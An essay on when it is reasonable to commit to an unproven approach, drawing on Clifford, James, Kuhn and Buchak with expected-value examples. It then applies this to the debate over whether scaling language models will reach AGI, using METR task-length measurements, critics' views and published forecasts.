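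It is harder to say how much evidence is sufficient. Van Inwagen, in *Is It Wrong Everywhere, Always, and for Anyone to Believe Anything*, examines what would happen if people followed the rule consistently. He mentions earlier philosophers who thought it makes demands nobody can meet, such as evidence that the future will resemble the past. The rule is easier to follow with credences. A little evidence for an approach may be too little to justify believing that it will work, but enough to justify giving it a 10% chance.

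The American philosopher William James, in *The Will to Believe* (1896), replied that people have two duties, to find truths and to avoid errors, and that Clifford cared only about the second. A person who never believes anything without proof avoids many errors but also misses many truths. James compared Clifford to a general who tells his soldiers to stay out of battle forever rather than risk a wound.

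James did not think that people may believe whatever they like. He let feeling decide only when a choice meets four conditions:

1. It is live, meaning that both options seem like real possibilities to the person choosing.
2. It is forced, meaning that there is no way to avoid choosing.
3. It is momentous, meaning that the opportunity is unique, the stakes are high and the decision is irreversible. If any of these is missing, James calls the choice trivial.
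4. The evidence cannot settle it.

Princeton University's *The Will to Believe* points out that any choice between doing something now and not doing it now is forced, because declining amounts to choosing not to do it. The choice between going out with an umbrella and going out without one is not forced, because you can stay at home. An invitation to join the explorer Fridtjof Nansen's expedition to the North Pole is momentous, because it is probably your only chance at that kind of fame and you lose it for good if you refuse. An engineer whose offer from a new company expires on Friday therefore faces a forced choice and possibly a momentous one.

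But she is forced to decide only whether to take the job, not whether the company's device will work, and James thought that scientific questions like the second could almost always wait. A chemist who spends a year testing a hypothesis and gets no clear answer has lost only a year. James did think that passion helps people make discoveries, and that the most useful investigator is eager for one side to be right and equally nervous about being deceived.

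The main objection to James is that the benefits of a belief are not evidence for it. *Prudential Arguments, Naturalized Epistemology, and the Will to Believe* describes how reasons about a belief's usefulness can conflict with reasons about its truth. Confidence may help a founder sleep and raise money, but those benefits are not evidence of whether a crystal will survive when she releases the pressure.

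She can also usually get the benefit without believing that the expedition will succeed. Someone could join Nansen while giving him a 20% chance of reaching the Pole. James partly avoids this objection because he measures belief by willingness to act, so anyone willing to act irrevocably counts as a believer. By that definition, the explorer can believe in the expedition while expecting it to fail, and Clifford would have no reason to condemn her belief.

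### Choosing a framework before it has proved itself

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn, in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), saw something like faith in how scientists choose between competing paradigms, the frameworks of assumptions, methods and model solutions that scientific communities share. Each side argues from its own paradigm, so Kuhn held that the arguments can persuade but cannot compel anyone who rejects their starting point. According to a passage on the book site 1000Kitap, he accepted that there can be good reasons to switch, but thought that adopting a new paradigm also takes an act of faith. The passage quotes him calling the switch "a conversion experience which cannot be forced".

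Early adopters of a new paradigm need faith because it can seldom do everything the old one could, so they give up tools that work for ones that may work later. Kuhn thought that scientists resist a new paradigm unless it seems to solve a recognised problem that nothing else can solve and seems likely to keep most of the field's existing ability to solve problems.

This describes people who work on untried technologies fairly well. It also describes those who stay with the old approach, since they are betting that it will eventually overcome its problem. But a technology can be tested independently of the paradigm. Physicists who disagree about why a material should superconduct can still agree on how to measure its resistance. The early adopters whom historians remember are mostly those whose paradigm won, so their success is poor evidence that such faith usually proves right.

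### Committing before the evidence is in

In *Can it be Rational to have Faith?*, the philosopher Lara Buchak (2012) defines faith in a claim by two conditions. The person does something that will turn out better than the alternative if the claim is true and worse if it is false, and she would rather commit to it now than look at more evidence before deciding. The definition does not mention strong belief.

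In one of her examples, Ann and Erin are both 90% sure that Dan can keep a secret. Ann tells him her secret. Erin first asks someone else about Dan, gets a good report, and then tells him hers. Only Ann shows faith in Dan, even though they have the same credence and both tell him.

Buchak rejects the idea that faith means believing more than the evidence supports. People acting on faith usually feel they are taking a risk, and someone who was certain would not. She also rejects the idea that faith means acting as if one were certain. A person who did that would stake a million dollars to win a penny, and would have to lie when asked how sure she was.

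Faith of Buchak's kind can be rational only if the person's credence is high enough to make the act the best choice on her present evidence. She also needs a reason not to wait for more evidence, because the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that evidence one can get without any loss is worth having, on average, whenever it might change what one does. She has such a reason if nothing she could learn would change her choice, or if the expected loss from waiting is greater than the expected benefit of the evidence. The second is more likely when delay does more harm, when her credence is already high, or when bad news would be inconclusive.

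Suppose a laboratory is deciding whether to put its whole budget into a new approach. With Buchak's payoffs, success is worth 10, failure is worth 0, and continuing with ordinary research is worth 1 whatever happens. The laboratory gives the approach a 30% chance of working. It could first run a pilot experiment, which gives a good result 90% of the time if the approach works and 20% of the time if it doesn't.

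Committing now is worth 0.3 × 10, or 3. If the laboratory runs the pilot, there is a 27% chance that the approach works and the pilot result is good. There is a 59% chance of a bad result, after which the approach has only about a 5% chance of working and the laboratory should return to ordinary research. With a free pilot, waiting is therefore worth

0.27 × 10 + 0.59 × 1 = 3.29

The pilot prevents many failures, but in 3% of cases it leads the laboratory to abandon an approach that would have worked. If a rival is close behind and delay reduces the value of success from 10 to 8, waiting is worth only 2.75, so committing now is better.

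| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Commit now | 3.00 |
| Run the pilot, with no cost of delay | 3.29 |
| Run the pilot, with delay reducing success to 8 | 2.75 |
| Run a pilot that is never wrong, with the same delay | 3.10 |

The last row shows that the quality of the missing evidence matters, because a perfect pilot would be worth the delay and this one isn't. If the laboratory had started with a credence of 60%, the pilot could not have changed its decision. Even a bad result would have left the approach with a 16% chance of working, and committing is the better choice at anything above 10%.

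None of this justifies the 30%. Buchak uses "rational" to mean consistent, and she notes that in this sense someone could rationally believe that aliens had abducted him. In *Lara Buchak replies* (Why Evolution Is True, 2013), a response to a blogger who had criticised her, she wrote that one "shouldn't manufacture high credences when the evidence doesn't yield them". She objects to one reading of James for the same reason. She agrees with him that postponing a decision is itself a decision, but does not think this permits anyone to raise a credence.

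Buchak (2017) argues in *Faith and Steadfastness in the face of Counter-Evidence* that faith also lets people finish long, risky projects that they might otherwise abandon when contrary evidence appears. Laser fusion supports her argument, since the researchers continued for ten years after missing their deadline. But a team with faith in an approach that cannot work would also continue, making its failure more expensive. A commitment is easier to defend if it lasts for a set period, after which the team decides again using what it has learned.

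### Betting without believing

Suppose a project costs 1 and returns 30 if it works, and has a 10% chance of working. The expected return is 0.1 × 30, or 3, so the expected net gain is 2. An investor can reasonably fund the project even if she believes it will probably fail. If she cares only about the average result, she should fund it whenever the chance of success is above 1 in 30, or about 3.3%.

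An investor with many such projects can rely on averages. If she backs twenty of them, she spends 20, and a single success returns 30. If the projects are independent, the chance that all twenty fail is 0.9²⁰, or 12%, so she has an 88% chance of making a profit even though she expects each project to fail. A founder has only one project and a 90% chance of losing what she put into it. If that is all her savings and ten years of her life, she may reasonably refuse a bet that the investor should accept.

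Someone who is 95% sure that a project costing 1 will succeed should still refuse to fund it if success returns only 1.02. Two people who agree that a project with the same cost has a 10% chance can disagree about whether to fund it because one thinks success would be worth 30 and the other thinks 5. They may mistakenly believe they are arguing about whether the technology will work.

Overconfidence still matters because it affects how much people are willing to pay. Suppose a project will return 30 if it works, and its true chance of working is 10%. It is then worth up to 3, but an investor who thinks the chance is 90% would pay up to 27. If she pays 10, she expects to gain 17, when the bet has an expected loss of 7. Calling the project "a long shot worth taking" is a good defence only if the price she paid was low enough for the true odds.

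### Why founders sound certain

Founders rarely say in public that their company will probably fail, and some of them sincerely expect it to succeed. If a hundred engineers estimate the chance that an idea will work, and their estimates scatter around 10%, the one who thinks it is 60% is the most likely to leave her job to pursue it. Her confidence may then show only that she was the most optimistic of the hundred. Competition has a similar effect, because a founder who says "10%" must compete for money with others who say "definitely". Funders who have already invested also gain from sounding sure, since it helps the company hire people and attract the next investor.

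Confidence can also make success more likely. James's example is a train full of brave passengers who let a few robbers loot it, because each fears that nobody will join him if he resists. If each passenger expected the others to resist, they all would, and nobody would try to rob trains. He concluded that some things cannot happen unless people first have faith that they will.

Funding can work in the same way. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an approach can work at all. If it can, a well-funded team has a 50% chance of finishing the job and a poorly funded one has a 5% chance. The chance of success is therefore 10% with good funding and 1% without it. Say each investor puts in 1 and gets back 30 on success. Each then expects to gain 2 if the others invest and to lose 0.7 if they don't. So if they all expect the money to come, or all expect it not to, their decisions make that expectation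 come true.

In this example shared belief makes success ten times as likely, but it could never raise the chance above 20%. Belief can affect whether and when anyone finishes the work, but not whether the laws of nature allow the technology to work or whether the approach can reach the goal. James accepted this limit, writing that in dealing with nature we are "recorders, not makers, of the truth". A forecast can also defeat itself, as Rutherford's remark about atomic energy did when it provoked Szilard. If enthusiasm for one approach takes money away from a better one, it can lower the overall chance of reaching the goal.

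Shared belief also makes popularity a poor guide to quality. James observed that most people's faith is "faith in some one else's faith", even for respectable beliefs such as the belief in molecules. If nine investors back a company because a famous tenth did, their ten investments reflect only one judgement of the company. An outsider who counts them as ten separate experts will be far too confident.

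Clifford's shipowner did not sail on his ship. Similarly, the people who lose most from a founder's certainty may be employees who accepted shares instead of salary. A founder who privately thinks the chance of success is 10% and says "it will work" misleads them. If she comes to believe her own pitch, she resembles the shipowner more closely. She could instead say that she has committed everything to the project and explain why a 10% chance is worth taking. She might raise less money this way, but the people who join her could decide for themselves whether to take the risk.

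### The comparison with religion

Some critics of AI companies use the word "faith" literally. Suzanne van Geuns, a scholar of religion, discusses them in The Immanent Frame's *Beginning the intelligence age* (2026). The investor Marc Andreessen's manifesto repeats "we believe" like a creed, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has announced an "intelligence age" to follow the industrial one. The philosopher Émile Torres calls such promises a "secular religion", invented by atheists whose lives lacked the meaning traditional religion provides. Torres grew up among evangelical Christians who expected the end of the world, later joined the movement that hoped for superhuman AI, and left it because its hopes looked too much like those of the evangelicals.

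Van Geuns does not defend the companies, but she doubts that calling them religious exposes anything. In her experience, people who set out to rescue dupes usually obscure more than they reveal. She treats "secular religion" as "not a gotcha but a guidepost", a sign that people face demands now for the sake of some vision of a better future. Her example is Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics" and in 1904 wanted eugenics to become a religious tenet of the future. Galton's ambition is a good reason to examine what his followers wanted from society, but it is not evidence about how traits are inherited, which biologists had to find out separately.

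Prohl (2026) goes further in *AI and Religion* and argues that AI has already become a religion, which she calls Artificial Religion. She defines religion as a cultural practice in which assumptions that go beyond verifiable causes take effect, and objects and habits make those assumptions plausible. Museums show AI in darkened rooms full of glowing networks. Book covers show a robot's hand reaching for a human one, as in Michelangelo's *Creation of Adam*. Millions of people carry a chatbot that answers any question at once, which makes it seem all-knowing and always present. Prohl writes that AGI does not exist, but that the idea of it already shapes how people talk about AI.

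Prohl's definition is useful for studying how a machine acquires authority, but it is very broad. An investor who believes in an unbuilt fusion plant partly because they have seen a beautiful model of it would nearly meet the definition. Prohl offers it only as an aid to analysis and says that users do not regard what they do as religion. Much of her evidence also concerns existing chatbots, which people can consult as if they were oracles without ever thinking about AGI. An engineer who expects AGI may regard the same chatbots as unreliable software.

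In *Prompts and Prayers*, Cheres, Groza and colleagues (2026) looked for religious themes in 2,051 posts and comments from six Reddit forums. They list parallels between the vocabularies of AI and religion. The singularity, a predicted moment when AI surpasses human intelligence, corresponds to the end times. Prompts correspond to prayers, and the unexplained workings of a model to the mysteries of faith. Experts' warnings about AI correspond to prophecies, so the comparison covers people who fear AI as well as those who welcome it.

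The study shows that some people talk this way, but not how many. Cheres and colleagues found the posts by searching for phrases such as "AI god", "worship AI" and "pray to AI". They then had a language model extract the "religious or spiritual points" from each post, which produced 7,857 statements. They argue that the religious framing came from the discussions themselves, because users chose religious words. But their search had selected posts partly for containing such words.

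Even a strong resemblance to faith is mainly evidence about the believers. People have a motive to accept a forecast of an end to disease and death apart from the evidence, as the shipowner had a motive to trust his ship. In a close community, people can also repeat one argument until it looks like many independent opinions. For both reasons, the number of believers and how sure they are should carry less weight.

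Religious-sounding talk among a technology's supporters is a weak reason to doubt the technology itself. Suppose someone gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by a certain date, then learns that its supporters talk like a religious movement. If such talk is equally common around technologies that succeed and those that fail, her estimate should stay at 30%. If it is twice as common around those that fail, her estimate should drop to about 18%. To find out which is true, researchers would need a list of technologies drawn up before anyone knew their outcomes.

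James thought the origin of a hypothesis did not matter, even if passion "may have whispered" it, as long as later experience confirmed it. He also thought that people who condemned Christianity for lack of evidence had made up their minds against it beforehand. Similarly, if a critic of AGI would reject any evidence for it because the people presenting it sound like preachers, her conviction no longer depends on the evidence.

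### Tests for a conviction

Four tests can help show whether a person's confidence depends on evidence. They concern how someone holds a belief, so they apply equally to enthusiasts and sceptics.

| Test | An enthusiast fails it when | A sceptic fails it when |
|---|---|---|
| Name a result that would change your mind | every failure means the project needs more money | every success means the task was too easy |
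| Give a date | it will work "eventually" | it will "never really" work |
| Show your past revisions | the deadline keeps moving but the confidence doesn't | the definition of success keeps moving but the doubt doesn't |
| Let your credence follow the evidence | only good news counts | only bad news counts |

The first test has some mathematics behind it. A person's credence now should equal the average of the credences she would have after each possible result, weighted by how likely she thinks each result is. In one of Buchak's examples, someone gives rain a 60% chance. She thinks there is a 65% chance that the forecaster will predict rain, which would raise her credence to 90%, and a 35% chance that he won't, which would lower it to 5%. The weighted average is about 60%. An enthusiast who says good results would make her surer but bad results would not make her less sure breaks this rule.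 If she expects her confidence only to rise, she should raise it now.

A date matters because years without success are also evidence. Suppose someone is 80% sure that an approach will work within twenty years and thinks that, if it does, it is equally likely to first work in any of those years. After ten years without success, her confidence that it will work within the original twenty should be 67%, and after nineteen years it should be 17%. She may have good reasons to be more confident, such as strong intermediate results, but she should be able to say what they are.

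A forecaster's past revisions are harder to fake than a promise to revise if the evidence changes. When the officials in charge of the Livermore laser missed their 2012 deadline, they admitted that they could not yet say whether it would ever achieve ignition, which is some evidence that their forecasts responded to results. But frequent revision is not necessarily good, because a forecaster who changes a prediction with every headline is also handling evidence badly.

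It can also be reasonable to barely change one's view in response to new evidence. Buchak notes that people who have already gathered a lot of evidence usually have more stable credences. A physicist should hardly change her view of perpetual motion when an inventor shows her a video of a wheel that keeps turning. She can still pass the first test by naming a result that would change her mind, such as several independent laboratories measuring more energy coming out of a sealed machine than went in, even though she thinks this extremely unlikely to happen.

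Founders and researchers need to apply these tests to their estimates of whether an approach will work, separately from their commitment to it. A laboratory that has promised to work on an approach for five years may keep that promise after a bad second year, but it should revise the odds of success it gave at the start.

An enthusiast and a sceptic about Chu's plan could take the tests together. Suppose the enthusiast gives the plan a 40% chance and the sceptic gives it 5%. They agree on ten hydrides to try by 2030. They also agree that there is a 30% chance of all ten failing if the plan can work, and that all ten will certainly fail if it can't. If all ten fail, the enthusiast's estimate should fall to about 17% and the sceptic's to about 1.5%. If one still superconducts at room temperature after the pressure is released, and other laboratories confirm it, both should say that the plan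 worked.

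## The dispute over scaling language models

The enthusiast and the sceptic about Chu's plan could agree on a test because both knew what the plan was. People who argue about language models often don't share an understanding of what is being proposed. A language model is a neural network that learns from a huge body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Scaling it means using more computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). The disputed claim is that scaling language models is enough to reach human-level intelligence, which most people in the argument call AGI.

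The claim that scaling language models is enough to reach AGI concerns one technical approach, so rejecting it leaves other routes open. Someone can also agree that larger models keep improving but deny that they will reach AGI. The word "enough" is unclear because developers have added several things to language models since the argument began.

### What counts as scaling

For several years, scaling meant only scaling up initial training. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes how developers collected much of the internet, built networks with hundreds of billions of parameters, and found that bigger models did better.

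The meaning of "scaling" widened in December 2024, when OpenAI released o1. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) calls o1 the company's first reasoning model. Developers train such models further by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to a correct answer. The model also writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, so it uses more computing power on each question. Developers then gave the models tools, so a model can now run the code it has written, read the error messages and try again.

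No leading developer now relies on initial training alone, and none pushed it to its limit before adding other methods. So neither "scaling worked" nor "scaling failed" is a good description of what happened. Enthusiasts can make their claim impossible to refute by counting every new method that uses a lot of computing power as scaling, and sceptics can do the same by treating every new method as proof that scaling was not enough.

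It is also hard to say how much each ingredient contributes. R&D World reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in an interview that better initial training makes the later steps faster, because a more capable model makes fewer mistakes while learning by trial and error. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonable arguments that greatly increasing reinforcement learning would bring a leap in programming ability by August 2025. Developers did greatly increase it, and progress sped up somewhat, but there was no very large jump.

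In November 2026 METR published a study of research inside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast as before, and METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR's finding implies that scaling in the narrow sense didn't cause the extra speed, though scaling may still have been helping, since computing power was still growing. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano partly disagree, finding that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the extra speed, as Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

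One new measurement could help separate the ingredients. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI has published how the perplexity of its models after initial training improved over time, and has asked other companies to do the same. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so it tracks initial training alone.

### Who doubts what

In 2026 Brockman said of AGI that he was "basically 70 to 80% there". He expected it within a couple of years, in an uneven form that could still handle almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. He sells the product, and nobody can check his percentage because AGI has no agreed definition. Scaling's record is a better argument for his side. Transformer's article is mostly about people looking for alternatives, yet it concedes that there is little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally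 Correct*, the philosopher Williams (2026) adds some results from the year. The most striking he reports is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, which a mathematician at Anthropic found with Claude and others have verified.

Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, doubts the design of language models. In 2025 he said, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs" (large language models). A language model learns by predicting the text itself. LeCun would prefer a system that also learns from images and sound, discards unimportant detail, and predicts what happens next in a more abstract form. A second system would act, observe the consequences and learn from them. He has started a company, AMI Labs, to build this. One argument for his approach is that people need little experience to learn a skill. A teenager in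 Florida can qualify for a driving licence after 50 hours of supervised practice, while Waymo's driverless cars have covered more than 200 million miles.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has a milder doubt. He called 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and said that now "it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He thinks somebody has to discover something more, but he did not say that larger models will stop improving or that language models are the wrong starting point. If a language model with a new way of learning became AGI, Sutskever would have been right and LeCun mostly wrong.

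The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks the mind has different parts that work in different ways, so no single method of prediction will reproduce it. He prefers hybrid systems, and his favourite AI is AlphaFold 3, which only predicts the structure of proteins. In a lecture at the Royal Society in October 2025, he argued that scaling laws are "empirical observations, like Moore's Law", and that Moore's Law had stopped holding. He also argued that models often fail on problems unlike those they were trained on, a weakness he first described in 1998. A language model that uses a separate program for arithmetic is a kind of hybrid, so Marcus could count some of its successes as evidence for his view.

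The most quoted evidence that other researchers share these doubts is a survey by a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), published in March 2025. Of those who answered, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current AI approaches would produce AGI. Someone who gives scaling a 30% chance would also call success unlikely, so this figure isn't a 76% probability of failure. Respondents may also have had different "current approaches" in mind, such as chatbots or reasoning models with tools. The survey is good evidence that most respondents thought AGI would need something besides scaling, but it is weak evidence about what that is.

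These people have changed their minds very little. LeCun repeated his claim in September 2026, and in the same month Marcus denied that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, was AGI. Richard Sutton may not have changed his mind either, although R&D World describes him as reversing course because he praised Marcus for exposing the limits of language models. Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* argued that general methods using a lot of computation beat attempts to copy human thinking. He could hold both views, since a system that learned entirely by trial and error would also use a general method and a lot of computation.

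### The length of tasks

METR supplied the most cited measurement in this dispute. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI models. They defined a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR finds it by fitting a curve to each model's successes and failures. In simplified form the curve is

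p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here p is the chance of success at a task, t is the time a person needs for it, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how quickly p falls as t increases. When t equals h, p is one half.

The choice of 50% makes a large difference. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two figures give a b of about 0.58. If the same curve holds at higher success rates, the horizon at 95% was about two minutes, so the five-hour figure would have been of little use to an employer who needs work to be right 19 times in 20.

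The 50% horizons Lee lists rise from 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, to 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, were at about a working week by November 2026.

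People quote different doubling times for this trend because they measure it over different periods. The figures in the first three rows of the table come from Greenblatt, and the figure in the last row comes from Faisal. The right-hand column converts each figure into growth per year.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| The whole record up to 2025 | 210 days | 3.3-fold |
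| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| 2025, up to August | 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| METR's update of November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

A working year is about fifty times as long as a working week. If the trend continues, the 50% horizon would reach a working year in the summer of 2028 at the fastest rate in the table and in early 2030 at the slowest. The choice of doubling time therefore changes the date by less than two years.

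It is harder to establish whether the trend has sped up, because METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it passes, and its test has too few that are hard enough for the newest models. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that most of the tasks behind the original trend took people eight hours or less. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228, but only 31 of those took eight hours or more. That was too few to measure Claude Opus 4.6 precisely, and its estimate of 12 hours had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The newsletter fasterplease reported in *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* that Claude Mythos Preview reached about 16 hours in May 2026, at the upper edge of what the test could measure.

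METR added much longer tasks for its November update, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The full title adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR estimated how long people would need for the new tasks, so the newest part of the trend relies more on estimated human times than the older part did.

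Scores on some tests have risen even faster. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples and applying it to a new case. The best score was about 3% in May 2025, and in September 2026 a developer reported 95% for its own model. If that figure is right, anyone who thought that systems built on language models could never solve such puzzles was wrong. The rise doesn't show which addition was responsible, and a test can't measure much further progress once models score close to 100%.

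Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects to treating any such score as an amount of ability. A degree Celsius is the same difference in temperature anywhere on the scale, but nobody knows whether going from 3% to 50% on a test is a bigger advance than going from 50% to 97%. Scores can show that one model is better than another, but not how much better. METR's horizon has the same problem although it is measured in hours, because going from one hour to two may not be the same gain in intelligence as going from twenty to forty.

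### From checkable tasks to human-level intelligence

Predicting human-level intelligence from these measurements also requires assuming that ability on tasks with a checkable answer carries over, at roughly the same pace, to work without one. That assumption has failed before. By 2018 language models were beating people on a test of reading comprehension but were still useless for most tasks, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* recalls. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a summary of the original study, already cautioned that models couldn't reliably do the work of a remote executive assistant and that the link between the trend and real-world impact was unclear.

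Witkin's *Against the METR graph* reviews the differences between METR's tasks and ordinary work, most of which METR had listed. A computer can score every task. No task involves working with or against anyone else, few require a person to conserve a scarce resource, and few penalize mistakes. Witkin concludes that the trend tells us almost nothing about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. That goes too far, since a great deal of paid programming is more like METR's tasks than like chairing a meeting. But there is good reason to expect the gap between AI's performance on such tasks and on ordinary work to persist. Reinforcement learning needs a way to tell right answers from wrong ones, so it improves models most on tasks with easily checked answers, which are also the easiest to include in tests.

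METR tested the premise directly in its November update by having models design new AI evaluations. Its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Proving the Riemann hypothesis doesn't count against this pattern, because a computer can check a formal proof line by line.

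Real work inside AI companies is another test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents, working on their own, completed 79% of research tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one. Naam used such figures to estimate the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. He got 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's test were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Some of that gap arises because METR's times are those of a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist in the same field might be up to ten times faster.

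Naam also concludes that ability on real work is growing far more slowly than the forecasts assume, but this conclusion depends on the success rate he chose. The first two rows below are OpenAI's figures for 2026. The last two come from fitting the curve given earlier to those figures, treating the tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long.

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
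| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend, while the 80% horizon barely moved. These figures are rough because the calculation extrapolates far from two data points, especially down to 13 minutes. They suggest how an enthusiast and a sceptic could both cite OpenAI's data accurately, since agents became much more likely to finish a long task but hardly more dependable on a short one.

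Enthusiasts can reasonably reply that AI may not need judgement of its own if it can do enough of the checkable part of AI research to help people find whatever is missing. METR's best guess was that about 80% of the current speed-up at Anthropic came from the company's use of its own AI. But Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the speed-up concerns abilities that are easy to measure, that it could be anywhere between 1.3-fold and 3-fold, and that Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% from the public version. In a smaller and less encouraging experiment, METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to speed up the training of a small language model. The best two achieved improvements of about 1% and 1.5%, The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reported in July 2026.

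If AI reaches human level because a language model helped to invent its replacement, those who expected AGI soon will have been right. The original claim will still not be settled, because something other than the language model will have been needed.

### Predictions that have come due

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 with Daniel Kokotajlo as its lead author, is the best-known detailed forecast from the enthusiasts. In it, AI takes over AI research and quickly surpasses people. Within months, readers were comparing it with actual results. tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* that GPT-5's horizon at 80% success was 25 minutes, and a reply pointed out that the scenario's curve reached four hours at the end of the year. Another reply compared scores on SWE-bench, a test of fixing faults in real software. The scenario predicted 85% by the end of August, and the best model had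 75%.

At the end of the year, Claude Opus 4.5 managed only 27 minutes on this measure, short of the four hours the scenario had forecast. By Naam's account, Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours early in 2026, a few months later than forecast. The scenario predicted faster growth after that. According to Naam, it had AI completing tasks that take people months by late 2026, whereas METR estimates that the best models can complete tasks that take about a week, even at a 50% success rate.

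*AI 2027* now looks too slow on a different quantity, how much AI speeds up AI research. If METR is right about Anthropic, that speedup is five months ahead of the scenario, according to statements from its authors that thezvi quotes in *Quickly, There's No Time*. One of them, Eli Lifland, moved his median date for an AI that outperforms human AI researchers from about 2030 to 2027. Kokotajlo, who had given only about a 4% chance to the acceleration that METR reported, wrote that the intelligence explosion would come in 2027 "after all". They had moved away from their own scenario before returning to it. Its main events are due in 2027, so nobody can grade them yet.

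Other forecasts by people who take rapid progress seriously were wrong in both directions. Greenblatt expected AI to speed up AI research by 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, as thezvi recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, but METR's estimate for Anthropic was much higher. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a forum post from early 2026, expected this growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing power, but in November 2026 it had not slowed. Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code by some time between June and September 2025. In *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, deBoer counts this prediction as a failure, and for code in general it was. He also claims that AI was not writing even half of all code in February 2026, which is harder to check because companies report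 only on their own code.

Marcus has the longest record among the sceptics. In 2022 he argued that scaling would not solve the core problems, and he later predicted that GPT-5 would disappoint. It did disappoint many users, but his prediction was a poor forecast of the trend. GPT-5's 50% horizon on METR's original tasks was 2 hours 17 minutes, up from 1 hour 50 minutes for the best earlier model, and the growth over the next year was much larger. His claim about the core problems has no deadline and no agreed test, so the results of the past four years cannot refute it.

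Marcus did better against a specific overstatement. In May 2025, people were reading METR's graph as showing that within a year AI would do a reasonable job on most of the messiest intellectual tasks that take over an hour. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus ridiculed this claim by pointing to a model's trouble finding the letter r in "strawberry". Ten months later, OpenAI's agents were completing 23% of research tasks that take two to four hours. Marcus was right that the claim was too strong, although a spelling mistake was poor evidence against it.

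Flat claims that AI would not do something have fared worst. The superforecasters gave an Olympiad gold medal in 2025 a 2.3% chance, which at least allowed for the possibility. Williams complains of sceptics who said outright that AI could not do things it now does, or that progress was about to stop.

### When human-level AI might arrive

Current forecasts differ by decades, and part of the reason is that they concern different events.

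| Who, in 2026 | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Brockman | AI that handles almost any intellectual task on a computer | Within a couple of years |
| Authors of *AI 2027*, November | AI that outperforms human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 |
| The same | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| thezvi, November | AI that can take over AI research | Under 50% in 2027, probably by the end of 2028 |
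| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, April and May | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, median year 2050 |

*AI 2027* and thezvi assume that nobody deliberately slows development. The institute's demanding definition requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Superforecasters who answered the same question gave a conditional median of 2047.

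The 2050 date applies only if AGI arrives this century, though people often quote it as the experts' expected date. Multiplying the 80% by one half gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so on these figures AGI becomes more likely than not only after 2050. This is approximate, because the two medians may come from different people.

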